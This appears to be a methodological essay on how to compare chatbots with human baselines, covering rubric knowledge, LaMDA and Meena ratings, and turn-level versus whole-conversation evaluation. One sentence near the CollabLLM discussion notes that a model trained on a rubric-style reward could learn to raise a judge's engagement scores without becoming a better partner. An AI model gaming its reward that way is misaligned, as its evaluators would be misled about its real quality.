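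An interesting answer takes more work to write than one that is only sensible and specific. If someone asks how to throw a ball, an answer that says to pick it up and throw it makes sense and is specific. Thoppilan and colleagues contrast this with a more satisfying answer that describes gripping the ball in both hands, swinging the arm and extending the elbow, and that uses 32 words instead of 14.

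Criteria about facts give writers a reason to make claims they would otherwise leave out. A reply like "That's a great idea" has no effect on groundedness, because the groundedness score covers only replies that make claims about the world. But it lowers informativeness, which is a share of all replies. Since the two scores differ only in what they divide by, they also show how often replies make such claims:

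share of replies with factual claims = informativeness / groundedness

For the largest LaMDA model, this ratio was 41.3 / 57.9, or 71%, before it learned from ratings and 62.3 / 73.2, or 85%, after the full training. No such figures have been published for the human writers, but their instructions included the same two criteria, and they had the same reason to replace a friendly remark with a fact.

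Knowing the criteria also helps writers and raters attach the same meaning to a word. "Specific," for example, is hard to agree on. For *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, researchers asked workers to rate how specific each reply was to its context. The workers' agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.12, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers suspected that the question was too hard to understand, so they asked instead how common the reply was, with more intuitive examples, and agreement rose to 0.31. Someone who receives only the word "specific" has to guess which of several meanings will count, and the tennis example removes most of that guesswork.

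LaMDA's writers had the list of qualities, but it is unclear whether they also had the raters' definitions and examples. Some may have known them anyway. In Google's announcement of the model, Thoppilan and colleagues describe the writers as human raters too, and add that different raters scored the writers' replies. If the writers had done rating work on the same project, they would already have known its standards.

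Even a small improvement in how clearly a reply fits the criterion can have a large effect on the score, because of how the votes combine. Thoppilan and colleagues counted a reply as specific if at least three of five raters said yes. If each rater independently says yes with probability p, then the reply earns the point with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Chance that a single rater says yes | Chance that at least three of five do |
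|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 94% |

A writer who turns a borderline reply into one that 70% of raters accept gains 34 points, not 20. Real raters share habits and instructions, so their votes aren't fully independent and the true gain would be smaller. But borderline replies are common in small talk, and a writer who has seen the rating form knows how to revise them to fit the criteria.

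Writers who know the criteria also tend to stop writing short replies. People usually answer "How are you?" with something like "Fine, thanks", which LaMDA's raters would probably have marked as generic. A writer who wants a better rating will mention a bad night's sleep or a trip to the beach.

Instructions can change the length of human replies without mentioning a rubric. The workers who wrote replies for *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* were asked for longer ones, but they were not aiming at a specificity score. Raters judged overall quality from 1 to 5 and scored the workers' replies above those from three computer systems. The extra length probably didn't help. The paper reports that raters tended to prefer shorter replies, since a generic reply suits almost any conversation. (It prints the correlation between length and score as 0.27, without the minus sign that this explanation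 requires.) The same instruction could therefore lower a human baseline when raters judge whether a reply is appropriate, and raise it when they also judge whether it is specific. The researchers wanted varied replies to train an automatic rater, and one-word answers were of little use for that. In a study that sets a human baseline, the same instruction would change the result by an unknown amount.

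### Looking things up

Access to search tools is the one mechanism with a published comparison, because Thoppilan and colleagues collected human replies both with and without it. People made well-supported claims more often when they could search. LaMDA, which could also search, scored 62.3% for informativeness, higher than people without search tools but far lower than people with them, so search access determined whether people outscored the model on this measure. For groundedness, LaMDA scored 73.2%, again far below people who could search.

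The rating rules make searching especially valuable. Raters checked every factual claim in a reply and marked the whole reply as incorrect if even one was unsupported. If a writer working from memory gets each claim right 90% of the time, a reply with three claims is fully correct only 73% of the time (0.9³). If searching raises the figure for each claim to 98%, the reply is fully correct 94% of the time (0.98³). Writers who can search can therefore do well on both informativeness and groundedness, while those without tools run a growing risk of losing the point for groundedness as they add facts to be more informative.

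Access to search is separate from knowledge of the criteria, and the rubric-knowledge effect is defined with tools held constant. But each makes the other more useful. Thoppilan and colleagues use the example of Rafael Nadal's age, which even an expert may not know offhand but can find in seconds. Someone chatting about tennis would usually guess or say "mid-thirties". A writer who knows that raters will check the answer has a reason to look it up. A researcher who gives people both the criteria and a search engine can't tell whether the criteria or the search engine raised the score.

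When a study is about ability and the model can search, people should normally be able to search too. When the study is about ordinary talk, it is better to follow what people do in that setting. For example, friends sometimes look things up while texting but mostly don't on a walk.

### Informed writers who don't try very hard

Everything so far suggests that writers who know the criteria will score higher than those who don't, but LaMDA's human baseline was weak in at least one respect. Raters found 25.7% of the model's replies interesting, a larger share than of the human replies, even though the writers knew that interestingness counted. Thoppilan and colleagues warn that the human scores "may be a weak baseline" because the crowdworkers had little training and no incentive to write high-quality replies. They add that very interesting replies are quite difficult to produce for limited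 pay.

This explanation is plausible, and it shows that some criteria are harder to meet on request than others. Anyone can make a reply more specific by repeating the topic. LaMDA's rating instructions define an interesting reply as one that catches someone's attention or is insightful, unexpected or witty, and few people can keep that up while answering many simple questions like "Do you like cats?" Raters also considered whether a reply was interesting only if they had already marked it sensible and specific.

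People can easily lose the warning when they pass the result on. In *Notes on Google's LaMDA paper*, which he labels as rough, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans called the model "superhumanly interesting". He had looked at the sample conversations, which seemed to support the result. But the model outdid crowdworkers who had little reason to try, and "superhuman" suggests a much stronger opponent.

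The model also had an advantage that has nothing to do with pay. LaMDA produced several candidate replies and showed only the one with the best predicted ratings, while a human writer presumably sent in a single reply. Suppose that a person writes something interesting one time in five. If that person wrote three replies to each opening and an editor always chose an interesting one when there was one, the share would rise from 20% to

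1 − 0.8³ = 49%

This is an upper limit, since real editors make mistakes and a person's second and third ideas tend to resemble the first. Even so, selection alone could raise a human score from below LaMDA's 25.7% to well above it.

Knowing the criteria raised LaMDA's human baseline, while low pay and a lack of training lowered it. The published results don't show which effect was larger for a given criterion. For specificity, knowledge probably mattered more, since the informed writers scored much higher than Meena's writers. For interestingness, effort and talent were probably the limit. The baseline therefore represents neither ordinary conversation nor the best that people can do.

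Better pay and more time would reduce the problem. The screened contractors who wrote WebGPT's human answers give a better idea of what informed people can do when they try. Researchers should be careful with bonuses for high ratings, though, because these reward effort but also give writers a stronger reason to write to the rubric, and both effects raise the baseline.

### When the model has learned the criteria

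The case for telling writers the criteria rests largely on what the model has already learned. LaMDA learned its criteria in several steps. Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with the model, and other crowdworkers marked whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting. Thoppilan and colleagues then trained the model to predict these marks. In use, LaMDA writes several candidate replies, drops any with a low predicted safety score, and ranks the rest by

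3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the predicted chance that raters will say yes. The user sees the reply with the highest total.

Suppose the candidate replies to "I love tennis" include "That's nice", with invented chances of 0.98 for making sense and 0.10 and 0.02 for the other two criteria, and the reply about Roger Federer, with 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30. With making sense weighted three times, the totals are 3.06 and 4.05, so the user sees the Federer reply. It leads by enough on the last two criteria that it would still win if its chance of making sense were almost 0.36 lower than that of "That's nice". A person who has read the form and chooses the Federer reply to earn the point is doing much the same thing, less precisely.

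Thoppilan and colleagues also used the predicted ratings to choose training text. They scored 2.5 million turns of conversation, kept 800,000 that were safe, sensible, specific and interesting, and trained the model to write replies like those. With these changes, the specificity of the largest model rose from 49.8% to 77.1%. After its full training, the smallest model reached 74.8%, higher than the largest model had scored before learning from ratings, though the largest was nearly 70 times its size.

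Developers now train on criteria more directly. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For arithmetic, the score can come from an answer key. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses checklists of criteria to produce the score, so that the method can be used on tasks without an answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, covers many variations, including training models of 4 billion to 235 billion parameters on criteria written by experts.

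One experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) gives a sense of what a model gains from training to the rating criteria. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on requests that each came with about seven criteria written by experts, and used a Gemini model as the rater. The average score on the training requests rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, and then fell. On 81 requests not used in training, the number of replies with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30. The average reply became a third shorter, so writing to a rubric doesn't always mean writing more. Scores improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, and the model still failed some criteria about content and facts.

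Human writers would probably show a similar pattern. Someone told that a reply should be under 100 words and end with a question can do both immediately, but being told that it should be factually correct doesn't teach them the facts. Knowing the criteria therefore probably has the largest effect on those that writers can meet by changing the form of a reply.

Training on a rubric can also produce real improvement. The models in *Rubrics as Rewards* did better not only on tests scored with rubrics but also on multiple-choice questions with known answers. So a trained model's higher score may reflect more than a closer fit to the criteria.

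### Is it fair to leave writers uninformed?

A model that has learned from thousands of rated replies has a clear advantage over someone who doesn't know their reply will be rated. If the model wins, the person can reasonably object that they were doing a different task. Burnell and colleagues' principle that people and systems should work under the same instructions supports this objection, at least for tests of ability.

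The objection is strongest for criteria that nobody could guess. LaMDA's safety rules count investment advice as unsafe. In one sample conversation, a user asks about Ford's share price and then whether to buy. LaMDA suggests a financial adviser and keeps declining as the user insists. A person answering the same question from a friend might well say "Sure, they make good trucks" and lose the safety point. They would lose it because they had never seen Google's rules, not because they lacked an ability that LaMDA has. A human safety score from uninformed writers would mostly measure how often people happen to follow a policy they haven't read.

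When writers know the criteria, however, their responses no longer represent ordinary human conversation. This matters most when researchers are trying to build a humanlike chatbot. Adiwardana and colleagues proposed the average of sense and specificity as a stand-in for human likeness. A model that reproduced ordinary small talk perfectly would average 82% on their openings, as their human writers did. Compared with LaMDA's informed writers, it would score at least 4 points below "human level" because it reproduced ordinary conversation.

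Adiwardana and colleagues checked their measure against human likeness. They asked raters whether replies looked like something a person might say, and compared the results with the average scores for sense and specificity. The two were closely related, with an R² of 0.96 (a value of 1 would mean that all the points lay on a straight line). But the points represented several chatbots and one group of human writers, who had the highest average score, 82%. The check therefore doesn't show whether the relationship holds above that score. Replies that average 90% might seem no more human than replies that average 82%, or even less human if they come across as too attentive.

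Telling writers the criteria can also be unfair to the model. Meena learned only to predict the next word in social media conversations, with no training on ratings, so its human writers would have had an advantage if they had known the criteria. The rubric did have some influence on Meena, because Adiwardana and colleagues compared settings by their scores. Sampling 20 candidate replies and keeping the most probable added about 10 points over sampling just one. LaMDA did train on the criteria, and its writers knew them. In both studies, then, the model and the writers had roughly similar exposure to the rubric, though perhaps not by design.

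The table combines the specificity figures from the two studies to cover all four cases. Its gaps are approximate because two of them compare a model with writers from another study.

| Model | Human writers | Specificity gap | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA before training on ratings (49.8%) | Uninformed (69%) | −19 | Whether a model that has only learned from text is as specific as people in ordinary talk |
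| LaMDA before training on ratings (49.8%) | Informed (79% or more) | −29 or lower | How far that model falls short of people who are aiming for the score |
| LaMDA after training (79%) | Uninformed (69%) | +10 | Whether the trained model is more specific than people normally are |
| LaMDA after training (79%) | Informed (79% or more) | 0 or lower | Which side meets the criterion better when both aim for it |

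The comparison in the third row has a legitimate use, though critics would call it unfair. A person deciding whether to chat with a model or a stranger doesn't care how either learned to be specific. If the model's replies are more specific and the person enjoys that, the model's training is no reason to disregard the result. The comparison is misleading when someone uses it to claim that people are less able to be specific. The results from LaMDA's informed writers suggest that people can score at least 79% on specificity when they know it is a criterion.

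Fairness is a good reason to tell writers the criteria when the claim is about ability and the model has trained on those criteria. But if the claim is about how people normally talk, the study is supposed to describe people who aren't trying to score well, so the disadvantage this gives them is a poor reason to tell them.

### How much to tell writers

A researcher who decides to tell writers the criteria still has to choose whether to give them only a list of qualities, as LaMDA's writers had, or the raters' whole form. The researcher could go further and let writers practice by answering 20 openings and seeing how raters scored them before they write the replies used in the comparison. Writers would still get far less practice than a model gets from thousands of rated replies, but they could learn from ratings in the same way.

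Giving writers more detail about the criteria brings them closer to the trained model's position and further from ordinary conversation. For a test of ability, it makes sense to give writers the whole rating form, because a writer who loses points by misreading "grounded" shows only that the instructions were unclear. Giving writers and raters the same definitions but different examples would make copying the examples less useful.

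The model should get the same written instructions as the writers, word for word, along with the same length limit and access to search. This puts the writers and the model on equal terms within the study, though it can't undo the model's earlier training. If the developer has published the criteria the model was trained on, the researcher can check them against the study's rubric. If not, it is safer to assume that a current model has learned to satisfy broad criteria such as relevance and helpfulness, and to be less sure about unusual ones.

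For a study of ordinary conversation, the instructions should leave out the criteria and anything that hints at them. A request for "thoughtful" or "engaging" replies names a quality that raters may well reward, and a minimum length rules out many replies that people would naturally give. "Reply as you would if a friend sent you this message" is probably enough. Researchers should also avoid recruiting writers who have already worked as raters on the project, because they may remember the criteria.

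## Choosing between ratings of single turns and of whole conversations

Raters can score each reply separately or judge a conversation as a whole, and this choice can determine whether people or the model score higher. In one set of recorded conversations, the same raters scored the chatbot Meena above people on single replies but below them on whole conversations.

### Why better replies can make a worse conversation

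Suppose speakers A and B each talk with a friend who wants to describe their first tennis tournament, and each speaker gives ten replies. Raters score every reply on whether it is sensible and whether it is specific. All of A's replies are both, such as naming a professional with a similar serve, asking about racket strings, or recalling a tournament of their own, so A averages 100%. B gives six replies like these, but the other four are "Oh no", "Go on", "Ha" and "Wow". All ten of B's replies are sensible and six are specific, so B averages (100 + 60) / 2 = 80%.

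The tennis player may well have enjoyed talking to B more. B's short replies came while the player was describing a match they had lost, and let them get on with the story. A's question about strings led them away from it, and after ten turns the player still hadn't described the final set. If A is a chatbot and B is the human baseline, the turn-level scores would put the chatbot 20 points ahead.

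Short acknowledgements aren't always better. If B had said "Wow" ten times, B would have averaged 50% and been a poor conversation partner. Whether an acknowledgement helps depends largely on what the other person does next, which someone rating only the acknowledgement doesn't see.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, state the problem formally. If R is the score for one reply, then the turn-level total for a conversation with K replies is

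R(reply 1) + R(reply 2) + … + R(reply K)

The value of the whole conversation, R\*, depends on whether the user achieved their goal and how much time and effort it took. A higher total of single-turn ratings doesn't guarantee a higher R\*. In one example, a model helps a user write an article by drafting an introduction and listing conclusions. Each is helpful alone, but the sections don't fit together.

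Comparing two possible replies therefore requires an estimate of what would follow each one. Suppose the tennis player has just mentioned losing the second set. A question about strings earns 1 point for its sense and specificity, and leaves a 30% chance that the player finishes the story. "Oh no" earns 0.5 and leaves an 80% chance. If finishing the story is worth 3 points to the player, the expected totals are

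question about strings: 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.9

"Oh no": 0.5 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.9

When a writer answers one turn of a stranger's conversation for a study, raters score only that reply and not its effect on the rest of the conversation. The writer never finds out whether the stranger finished the story, and doesn't have to keep talking to someone who has lost interest. A writer who knows that specific replies earn points has a reason to ask about a detail like the strings, and isn't penalized if the question puts the stranger off. In a live conversation, the same writer would at least see the effect on the other person.

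### Faults that build up over several turns

Repetition is the clearest example of a fault that raters can miss when they see only a single reply. Adiwardana and colleagues found that in about a third of live conversations with an early version of Meena, the chatbot repeated itself towards the end. In one, it said it would love to go to Japan, which was a good answer the first time, but said so again when the user asked whether it was lying and then complained of being shut out.

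Raters who score one turn at a time can catch repetition if they see enough of the earlier conversation. Adiwardana and colleagues added a rule that removed candidate replies with long stretches of text from earlier turns, and Meena's average for sense and specificity, rated turn by turn in live conversations, rose from 74% to 79%. Raters had far less chance to notice repetition in the static benchmark, because its openings were only one to three turns long.

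Raters can also miss contradictions when they see only part of a conversation. If a speaker says they like science fiction films and then says they don't like films, a rater who sees both remarks can mark the second as not sensible. If the remarks are 20 turns apart and the rater sees only the last three turns, the rater will mark both as sensible.

Asking constant questions and taking over the topic are harder to catch, because each reply may be fine on its own. A question about someone's job is friendly, but ten in a row can feel like an interview. One story about your own tournament shows interest, but five leave the other person little chance to talk about theirs.

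*What makes a good conversation?* (2019) measured the effect of asking questions. Crowdworkers chatted with one of 28 versions of a chatbot for six turns and then rated the whole conversation. They found the chatbot most engaging when it asked a question in 65.7% of its turns, but rated it the best listener at 48.9%. The rate in the human conversations used for training was 28.8%. A writer who aims to be engaging should therefore ask more questions than one who aims to listen well, and both might ask more than people normally do.

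Rating whole conversations didn't reliably expose excessive questioning, however. When the chatbot asked a question in nearly every turn, only 11.9% of workers said it asked too many. The task was to get to know each other, which may have made the questions seem reasonable. According to the paper, people might tolerate them less in real life. Six turns may also be too few for questions to become tiresome.

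On the four-point scale for questions, 3 was the best score and 4 meant too many, so raters could at least report the problem. Researchers could use a similar scale for how much a speaker talks about themselves, because raters can't report excess on a scale where more is always better.

### The same conversations rated both ways

*Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) gives the best evidence that a result can reverse depending on whether people rate single turns or whole conversations. It used live conversations published by Adiwardana and colleagues: 40 between a person and Meena, 44 between a person and an older chatbot called Mitsuku, and 40 between two people, one of whom took the place of the chatbot. Five crowdworkers rated three replies from each conversation, then read and rated the whole conversation. They didn't know which conversations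 involved a chatbot.

| Overall impression, 1 to 5 | Mitsuku | Meena | People | Meena's score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single replies | 3.81 | 4.19 | 3.85 | +0.34 |
| Whole conversations | 3.10 | 4.11 | 4.60 | −0.49 |

Meena also scored above people on all eight detailed questions about single replies, including whether the replies were interesting and specific. But people scored above Meena on all ten detailed questions about whole conversations. Their largest lead was in how deeply they discussed topics, where they averaged 2.78 out of 3 and Meena averaged 2.28.

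Mitsuku scored almost as high as people on single replies, but 1.5 points lower than people on whole conversations. Someone who saw only the turn-level results might conclude that an old chatbot had nearly reached human level.

This comparison avoids many of the problems of comparing separate studies, because both kinds of rating used the same conversations and workers. But the three replies came from only part of each conversation. The paper describes them as hand-selected in one place and randomly sampled in another, and hand selection could have favoured one side. The detailed questions also differed between the two kinds of rating, so the overall impressions in the table are the fairest comparison. Mehri and Eskenazi suggest that a weaker reply can sometimes lead to a better conversation, which fits the results, but they did not test whether this caused the reversal.

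A separate question is how well the average of the turn ratings predicts what the user thought of the conversation. In *What is wrong with you?*, Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2022) studied spoken conversations between the public and a chatbot on Amazon's Alexa. Users could rate the conversation from 1 to 5 when it ended. Annotators later read the transcripts, marked each of the chatbot's replies as appropriate or not, and gave the whole conversation their own rating.

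The average of the annotators' turn marks correlated at 0.50 with their own ratings of the whole conversation, but at only 0.16 with the users' ratings. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line relationship with the turn marks accounts for 25% of the variation in the annotators' conversation ratings and less than 3% of the variation in the users'. Part of the difference may arise because the annotators read transcripts, which leave out tone of voice. Users might also have forgotten earlier parts of a conversation that annotators could reread.

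The users' reactions were more informative. A program scored how positive or negative each user's remarks sounded, and the average correlated at 0.38 with the users' ratings. In a static evaluation, nobody responds to the reply, so researchers don't have this information.

### Live conversations with turn-level ratings

Adiwardana and colleagues used turn-level ratings in both their static and interactive tests, so comparing the two shows what happened when the setting changed while the unit of rating stayed the same.

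| Average for sense and specificity | Static | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| People | 82% | 86% |
| DialoGPT | 51% | 48% |
| Cleverbot, an older chatbot | 44% | 56% |

The human average was 4 points higher in live conversations, with sense rising from 94% to 97% and specificity from 69% to 75%. This increase can't be attributed to the live setting alone, because the writers also differed. Crowdworkers wrote the static replies, while 21 volunteers from inside the company held the live conversations and knew they were talking to another person. Colleagues may have more to say to each other, and volunteers may take more interest than paid workers answering a long list of openings.

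The topics also differed, since people in live conversations could talk about whatever they wanted, while the static writers had to answer the opening they received. Adiwardana and colleagues suspect that Cleverbot gained 12 points partly because it could steer towards familiar topics and because many of its live turns were greetings and goodbyes, which it handled well. People could have benefited in the same ways. To isolate the effect of the setting, researchers would need the same people to write in both settings, in random order, on similar topics.

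DialoGPT came close to people in its developers' single-turn comparison but averaged only 48% in Meena's interactive test, where people averaged 86%. The low interactive score doesn't show that its good single replies failed to make a good conversation, because it scored 51% in the static test, and the 3-point difference is no larger than the margin of error reported for the interactive result.

Other differences between the studies probably matter more. DialoGPT's developers had raters choose between its replies and replies people had posted on Reddit, whereas Meena's raters marked each reply for sense and specificity. Adiwardana and colleagues also had to write their own software for choosing DialoGPT's words, and couldn't use the reranking step with which it had scored slightly above people in the earlier study. DialoGPT's result shows how much a chatbot's standing can vary between tests,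 but we can learn little from it about turn-level and dialogue-level ratings.

### How well each method separates good from bad

Smith and colleagues compared rating methods by testing which could best detect differences between chatbots. In a pairwise method, a rater chooses between two chatbots. In a single-model method, the rater scores one chatbot at a time. With either method, raters can judge single turns or whole conversations.

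Their main chatbot was a version of BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters. They compared it with an otherwise identical version that could give shorter replies, a much smaller version, and a version that had learned from Reddit but had no further training on conversations. They expected the main chatbot to be better than all three, so they treated a higher win rate as a sign of a more sensitive method. The table gives its win rates when raters judged which chatbot they would prefer in a long conversation. (For the single-model methods, the researchers calculated win rates from the separate scores.)

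| Main chatbot compared with | Pairwise, turns | Pairwise, dialogues | Single-model, turns | Single-model, dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version with shorter replies | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Smaller version | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Version without conversation training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

No method was best for all three comparisons. Pairwise turn ratings were by far the most sensitive to the lack of conversation training, probably because the model without it often gave replies that didn't fit what the user had just said. Users notice this immediately during a chat, especially when they see a better reply alongside. Dialogue-level ratings were slightly better at detecting the subtler differences between the large and small versions.

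Some of the 93% comes from how the researchers counted. They ignored the first turn and gave each conversation to the chatbot that won most of the remaining five. Counted one turn at a time, the main chatbot won 82%. If each of the five turns were an independent contest with an 82% chance of winning, it would win at least three of them

10 × 0.82³ × 0.18² + 5 × 0.82⁴ × 0.18 + 0.82⁵ = 96%

of the time, close to the observed figure. One study could therefore report 82% and another 93% from exactly the same votes.

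Length had a much larger effect when raters saw both chatbots side by side. A model's replies are often longer than people's, so a pairwise method could increase the model's lead because of length alone. A sensitive method will find a difference more quickly, but it may not be the difference the researcher meant to measure.

The rating of a single turn can also depend on something trivial. The large version won only 26% of first turns against the small one, apparently because it was less likely to begin with "Hi" or "Hello". Human writers who skip the greeting might be rated lower for the same reason.

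Another drawback of pairwise turn ratings is that they don't show how a bad reply affects later turns. After each choice, the winning reply became part of the conversation and both chatbots continued from there, so a chatbot that gave the worse reply never had to continue from it. The same would be true if one of the two were a person.

Dialogue-level ratings are also biased, because later turns tend to count for more. Smith and colleagues found this when they compared raters' marks for each turn with their final scores. Someone who talks well for five turns and ends badly may therefore score lower than someone who does the reverse. Scores from the single-model methods also varied by collection day, so the researchers had all four chatbots rated at the same time. The study compared only chatbots, so its results show what each method can detect, but not which method is fairest to people.

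### A long role-play with a fixed script

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025) report that over 23 turns of a negotiation, ratings of the model's replies fell while ratings of the human replies rose. Nobody in the study held a conversation, so the result doesn't establish that people are better at sustaining one.

The human replies came from a company that makes communication training software. In its simulations, a user chooses what to say to a virtual character, whose lines are already written. Lu and colleagues used the character's lines from the "best-practice path", the sequence of choices that leads to the best outcome. These are found responses, but they are also professional scripts for a planned conversation, so they are closer to a drug information centre's carefully checked answers than to Reddit comments.

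The model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, further trained on 90 of these scenarios. At each turn it had to write a line that would fit between the user's previous and next lines, which were both fixed. It was instructed to give the shortest possible reply, in no more than one sentence. The human lines were often two or three sentences long.

The user's fixed lines gave the human script a clear advantage. At turn 12, the scripted character offers a free consultant for two weeks, and the user replies, "I appreciate the suggestion". The model's character instead refuses to give a discount, so the user's reply doesn't fit. Only 5% of participants preferred the model's line. The model had access to the user's next line and should have written something it could follow, but the company had written that line to follow the scripted offer.

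The 38 participants rated separate replies, each in about half of the conversation. The change over time can be worked out from the statistical model that Lu and colleagues fitted to the ratings. If human replies are its baseline, overall quality on the five-point scale changed by the following amounts per turn:

human replies: +0.027

model replies: 0.027 − 0.029 = −0.002

Over the 22 steps from the first turn to the last, this comes to a rise of about 0.6 points for the human script and a fall of about 0.04 for the model. The gap widened almost entirely because the human ratings improved. One possible reason is that the scripted negotiation built towards an agreement, with concessions and a final deal that made sense given the earlier lines.

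The study is good evidence that a small model struggled to fill gaps in a professional script. It would be better evidence about conversation if the user could respond differently to each version and raters then judged both conversations as a whole. The human side would still be scripted, though, so testing a claim about people in conversation would require people to play the character live.

### Training and testing for the end of the conversation

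Developers have also had to distinguish good turns from good conversations, because rewarding a model for each reply separately can favour an immediate answer over a question that would lead to a better answer later.

Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama by rewarding replies for their effect on later turns. For each possible reply, another model played the user and continued the conversation for a few turns. The reward depended on how these simulated conversations turned out, including whether the task succeeded, how much text the user had to read and write, and how engaging the exchange was.

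In one of their examples, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. The original model wrote the program at once and, without asking, made it remove punctuation and common words. The newly trained model first asked what the user wanted. A model that rated the two replies for immediate helpfulness rated the finished program higher. The score that took later turns into account was much higher for the question, because the user's answer led to a program that worked.

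Next, 201 people wrote documents with an assistant over at least eight turns. Compared with the original model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. People rated their experience every few turns, and ratings of the original model fell later in the conversation. A third assistant, which had only received instructions to ask more questions, frustrated some users, one of whom complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over."

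In a separate test with both clear and ambiguous questions, the training raised the share of ambiguous questions on which the model asked for clarification from 16% to 53%, but lowered the share of clear questions it answered directly from 90% to 72%. The reward was also a kind of rubric, so the model could learn to get higher engagement scores from the judge without becoming a better conversation partner.

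Rating single turns could put a model that asks clarifying questions at a disadvantage against people. A human writer who has only one reply can't ask a question and answer later, so the writer will probably guess what the other person meant. Raters may prefer that guess, although the model's question would have been more useful in a real conversation.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when a user reveals a request gradually. They split complete task instructions into pieces and had a model play a user who gave at most one piece per turn. In one task, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, which would take three hours if none melted. But two melt every 15 minutes, or eight an hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. "Three hours" is a good reply until the user mentions the melting, and then the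 assistant has to give up that answer.

The models performed on average 39% worse when they received the instructions in pieces over several messages than when they received the complete instructions at the start. GPT-4.1's score on the maths problems fell from 91.7% to 70.7%. Splitting up the information wasn't enough to cause the drop, because the models did almost as well as with the complete instructions when they received all the pieces in one message. When the pieces were spread over several messages, the models often answered too early, filled in missing details with assumptions, and then relied on those answers even when later messages contradicted them.

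An average hides part of the problem. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times and defined two further measures:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but their results varied much more between conversations. A comparison with people should therefore report the spread of conversation scores as well as the average, since two speakers with the same average may differ in how often their conversations go badly wrong.

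The 15 models in that study are now old, but the problem persisted in later tests. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested ten models that could retrieve documents, and all ten became less reliable when questions were split across messages. The problem seems fixable. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reduced it by having a separate component rewrite users' messages as explicit instructions. *Found in Conversation* (2026) largely closed the gap by training models on their own behaviour with complete requests and teaching them to wait to answer until they had enough information.

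None of this work provides a human baseline for the assistant's role. People might ask about the snowballs before answering, or they too might say "three hours" and correct themselves later. Researchers could find out by giving people the same pieces in live conversations and scoring their final answers.

### When each unit of rating is defensible

Turn-level ratings make sense when people will use the model for single replies. Someone who posts a medical question on a forum may get one answer and never write back, so raters can reasonably judge that answer alone. The result supports a claim about the quality of single replies, and the researcher should word it that way.

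Ratings of single turns are also useful for finding where a conversation went wrong. Raters should see everything said up to that turn, and ideally what the other person said next. If the aim is to judge what a speaker could reasonably have known at the time, it is better to hide the next remark.

Showing that a model converses as well as people requires ratings of whole, live conversations. The human speakers should talk to the same kind of partner as the model does, and their conversations should have the same starting point and a similar length. Recorded conversations between friends would be a poor match for a chatbot meeting a stranger. If the claim is about what people enjoy, the partner's rating should take priority, because outside raters may disagree with it. The conversations need to be long enough for repetition and constant questions to become annoying.

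When a conversation has a purpose, researchers should measure whether it succeeded as well as how good it seemed, because an assistant can be pleasant and relevant throughout and still fail to book the right train. *ToolTurns* measures both, with a quality score for the whole dialogue and a separate yes-or-no judgement of whether the assistant fully resolved each user request.

Dialogue-level ratings cost more because each conversation yields only one score per rater. A hundred conversations with seven replies each provide 700 turns to rate, but this overstates the advantage, since replies in the same conversation tend to resemble each other. If their scores have a correlation of 0.2, which is an invented but plausible figure, the 700 turns carry about as much information as

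700 / (1 + 6 × 0.2) = 318

independent ones. Treating them as 700 would make the margin of error look about a third smaller than it is.

Researchers can often collect both kinds of rating from the same conversations. It is better to use different raters for each, because someone who has just marked seven replies for specificity may judge the whole conversation by how specific it was. If the gap between human and model scores has the same sign in both sets of ratings, the choice between them matters less to the conclusion. If the signs differ, as they did for Meena, researchers should report both results and base any claim about conversation on the ratings of whole conversations.

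Rating whole conversations doesn't remove the effect of telling writers the criteria. A speaker who knows that raters reward curiosity can ask more questions, and one who knows they reward depth can stay on a topic after the other person has tired of it. In a live conversation, though, the speaker has to continue with a partner who may be getting bored and who can report that in the final rating.

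## Measuring how much knowledge of the criteria adds to the human score

The rise in human specificity from Meena to LaMDA has several possible causes, which researchers can't separate after the fact. They can measure the effect of knowing the criteria in a new experiment, by randomly assigning writers to different instructions and having the same raters score every reply. The difficult part is creating two groups of writers who differ only in what they know about the criteria.

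### Three groups of writers

The researchers choose the openings, recruit writers from a single pool, and assign each writer at random to one of three groups.

| Group | What the writers receive |
|---|---|
| Plain | The opening, with "Reply as you would if a friend sent you this message" |
| Equal care | The same, plus a request to spend about three minutes on the reply, reread it and improve it |
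| Rubric | The same as the equal-care group, plus the raters' full form with its definitions and examples |

Randomising writers is better than randomising single replies, because a writer who has read the form can't forget it before the next opening. All three groups answer the same openings with the same pay and tools.

Writers who receive the criteria learn what counts, but they also learn that someone will be checking, which alone may make them try harder. The equal-care group is needed to separate these effects. A researcher who compared the rubric group only with the plain group would credit the rubric with any gain that a request for effort would have produced. The rubric-knowledge effect is the difference between the rubric group and the equal-care group, with effort, time and tools held equal. Like the plain prompt, the request for care must not contain hints about the criteria.

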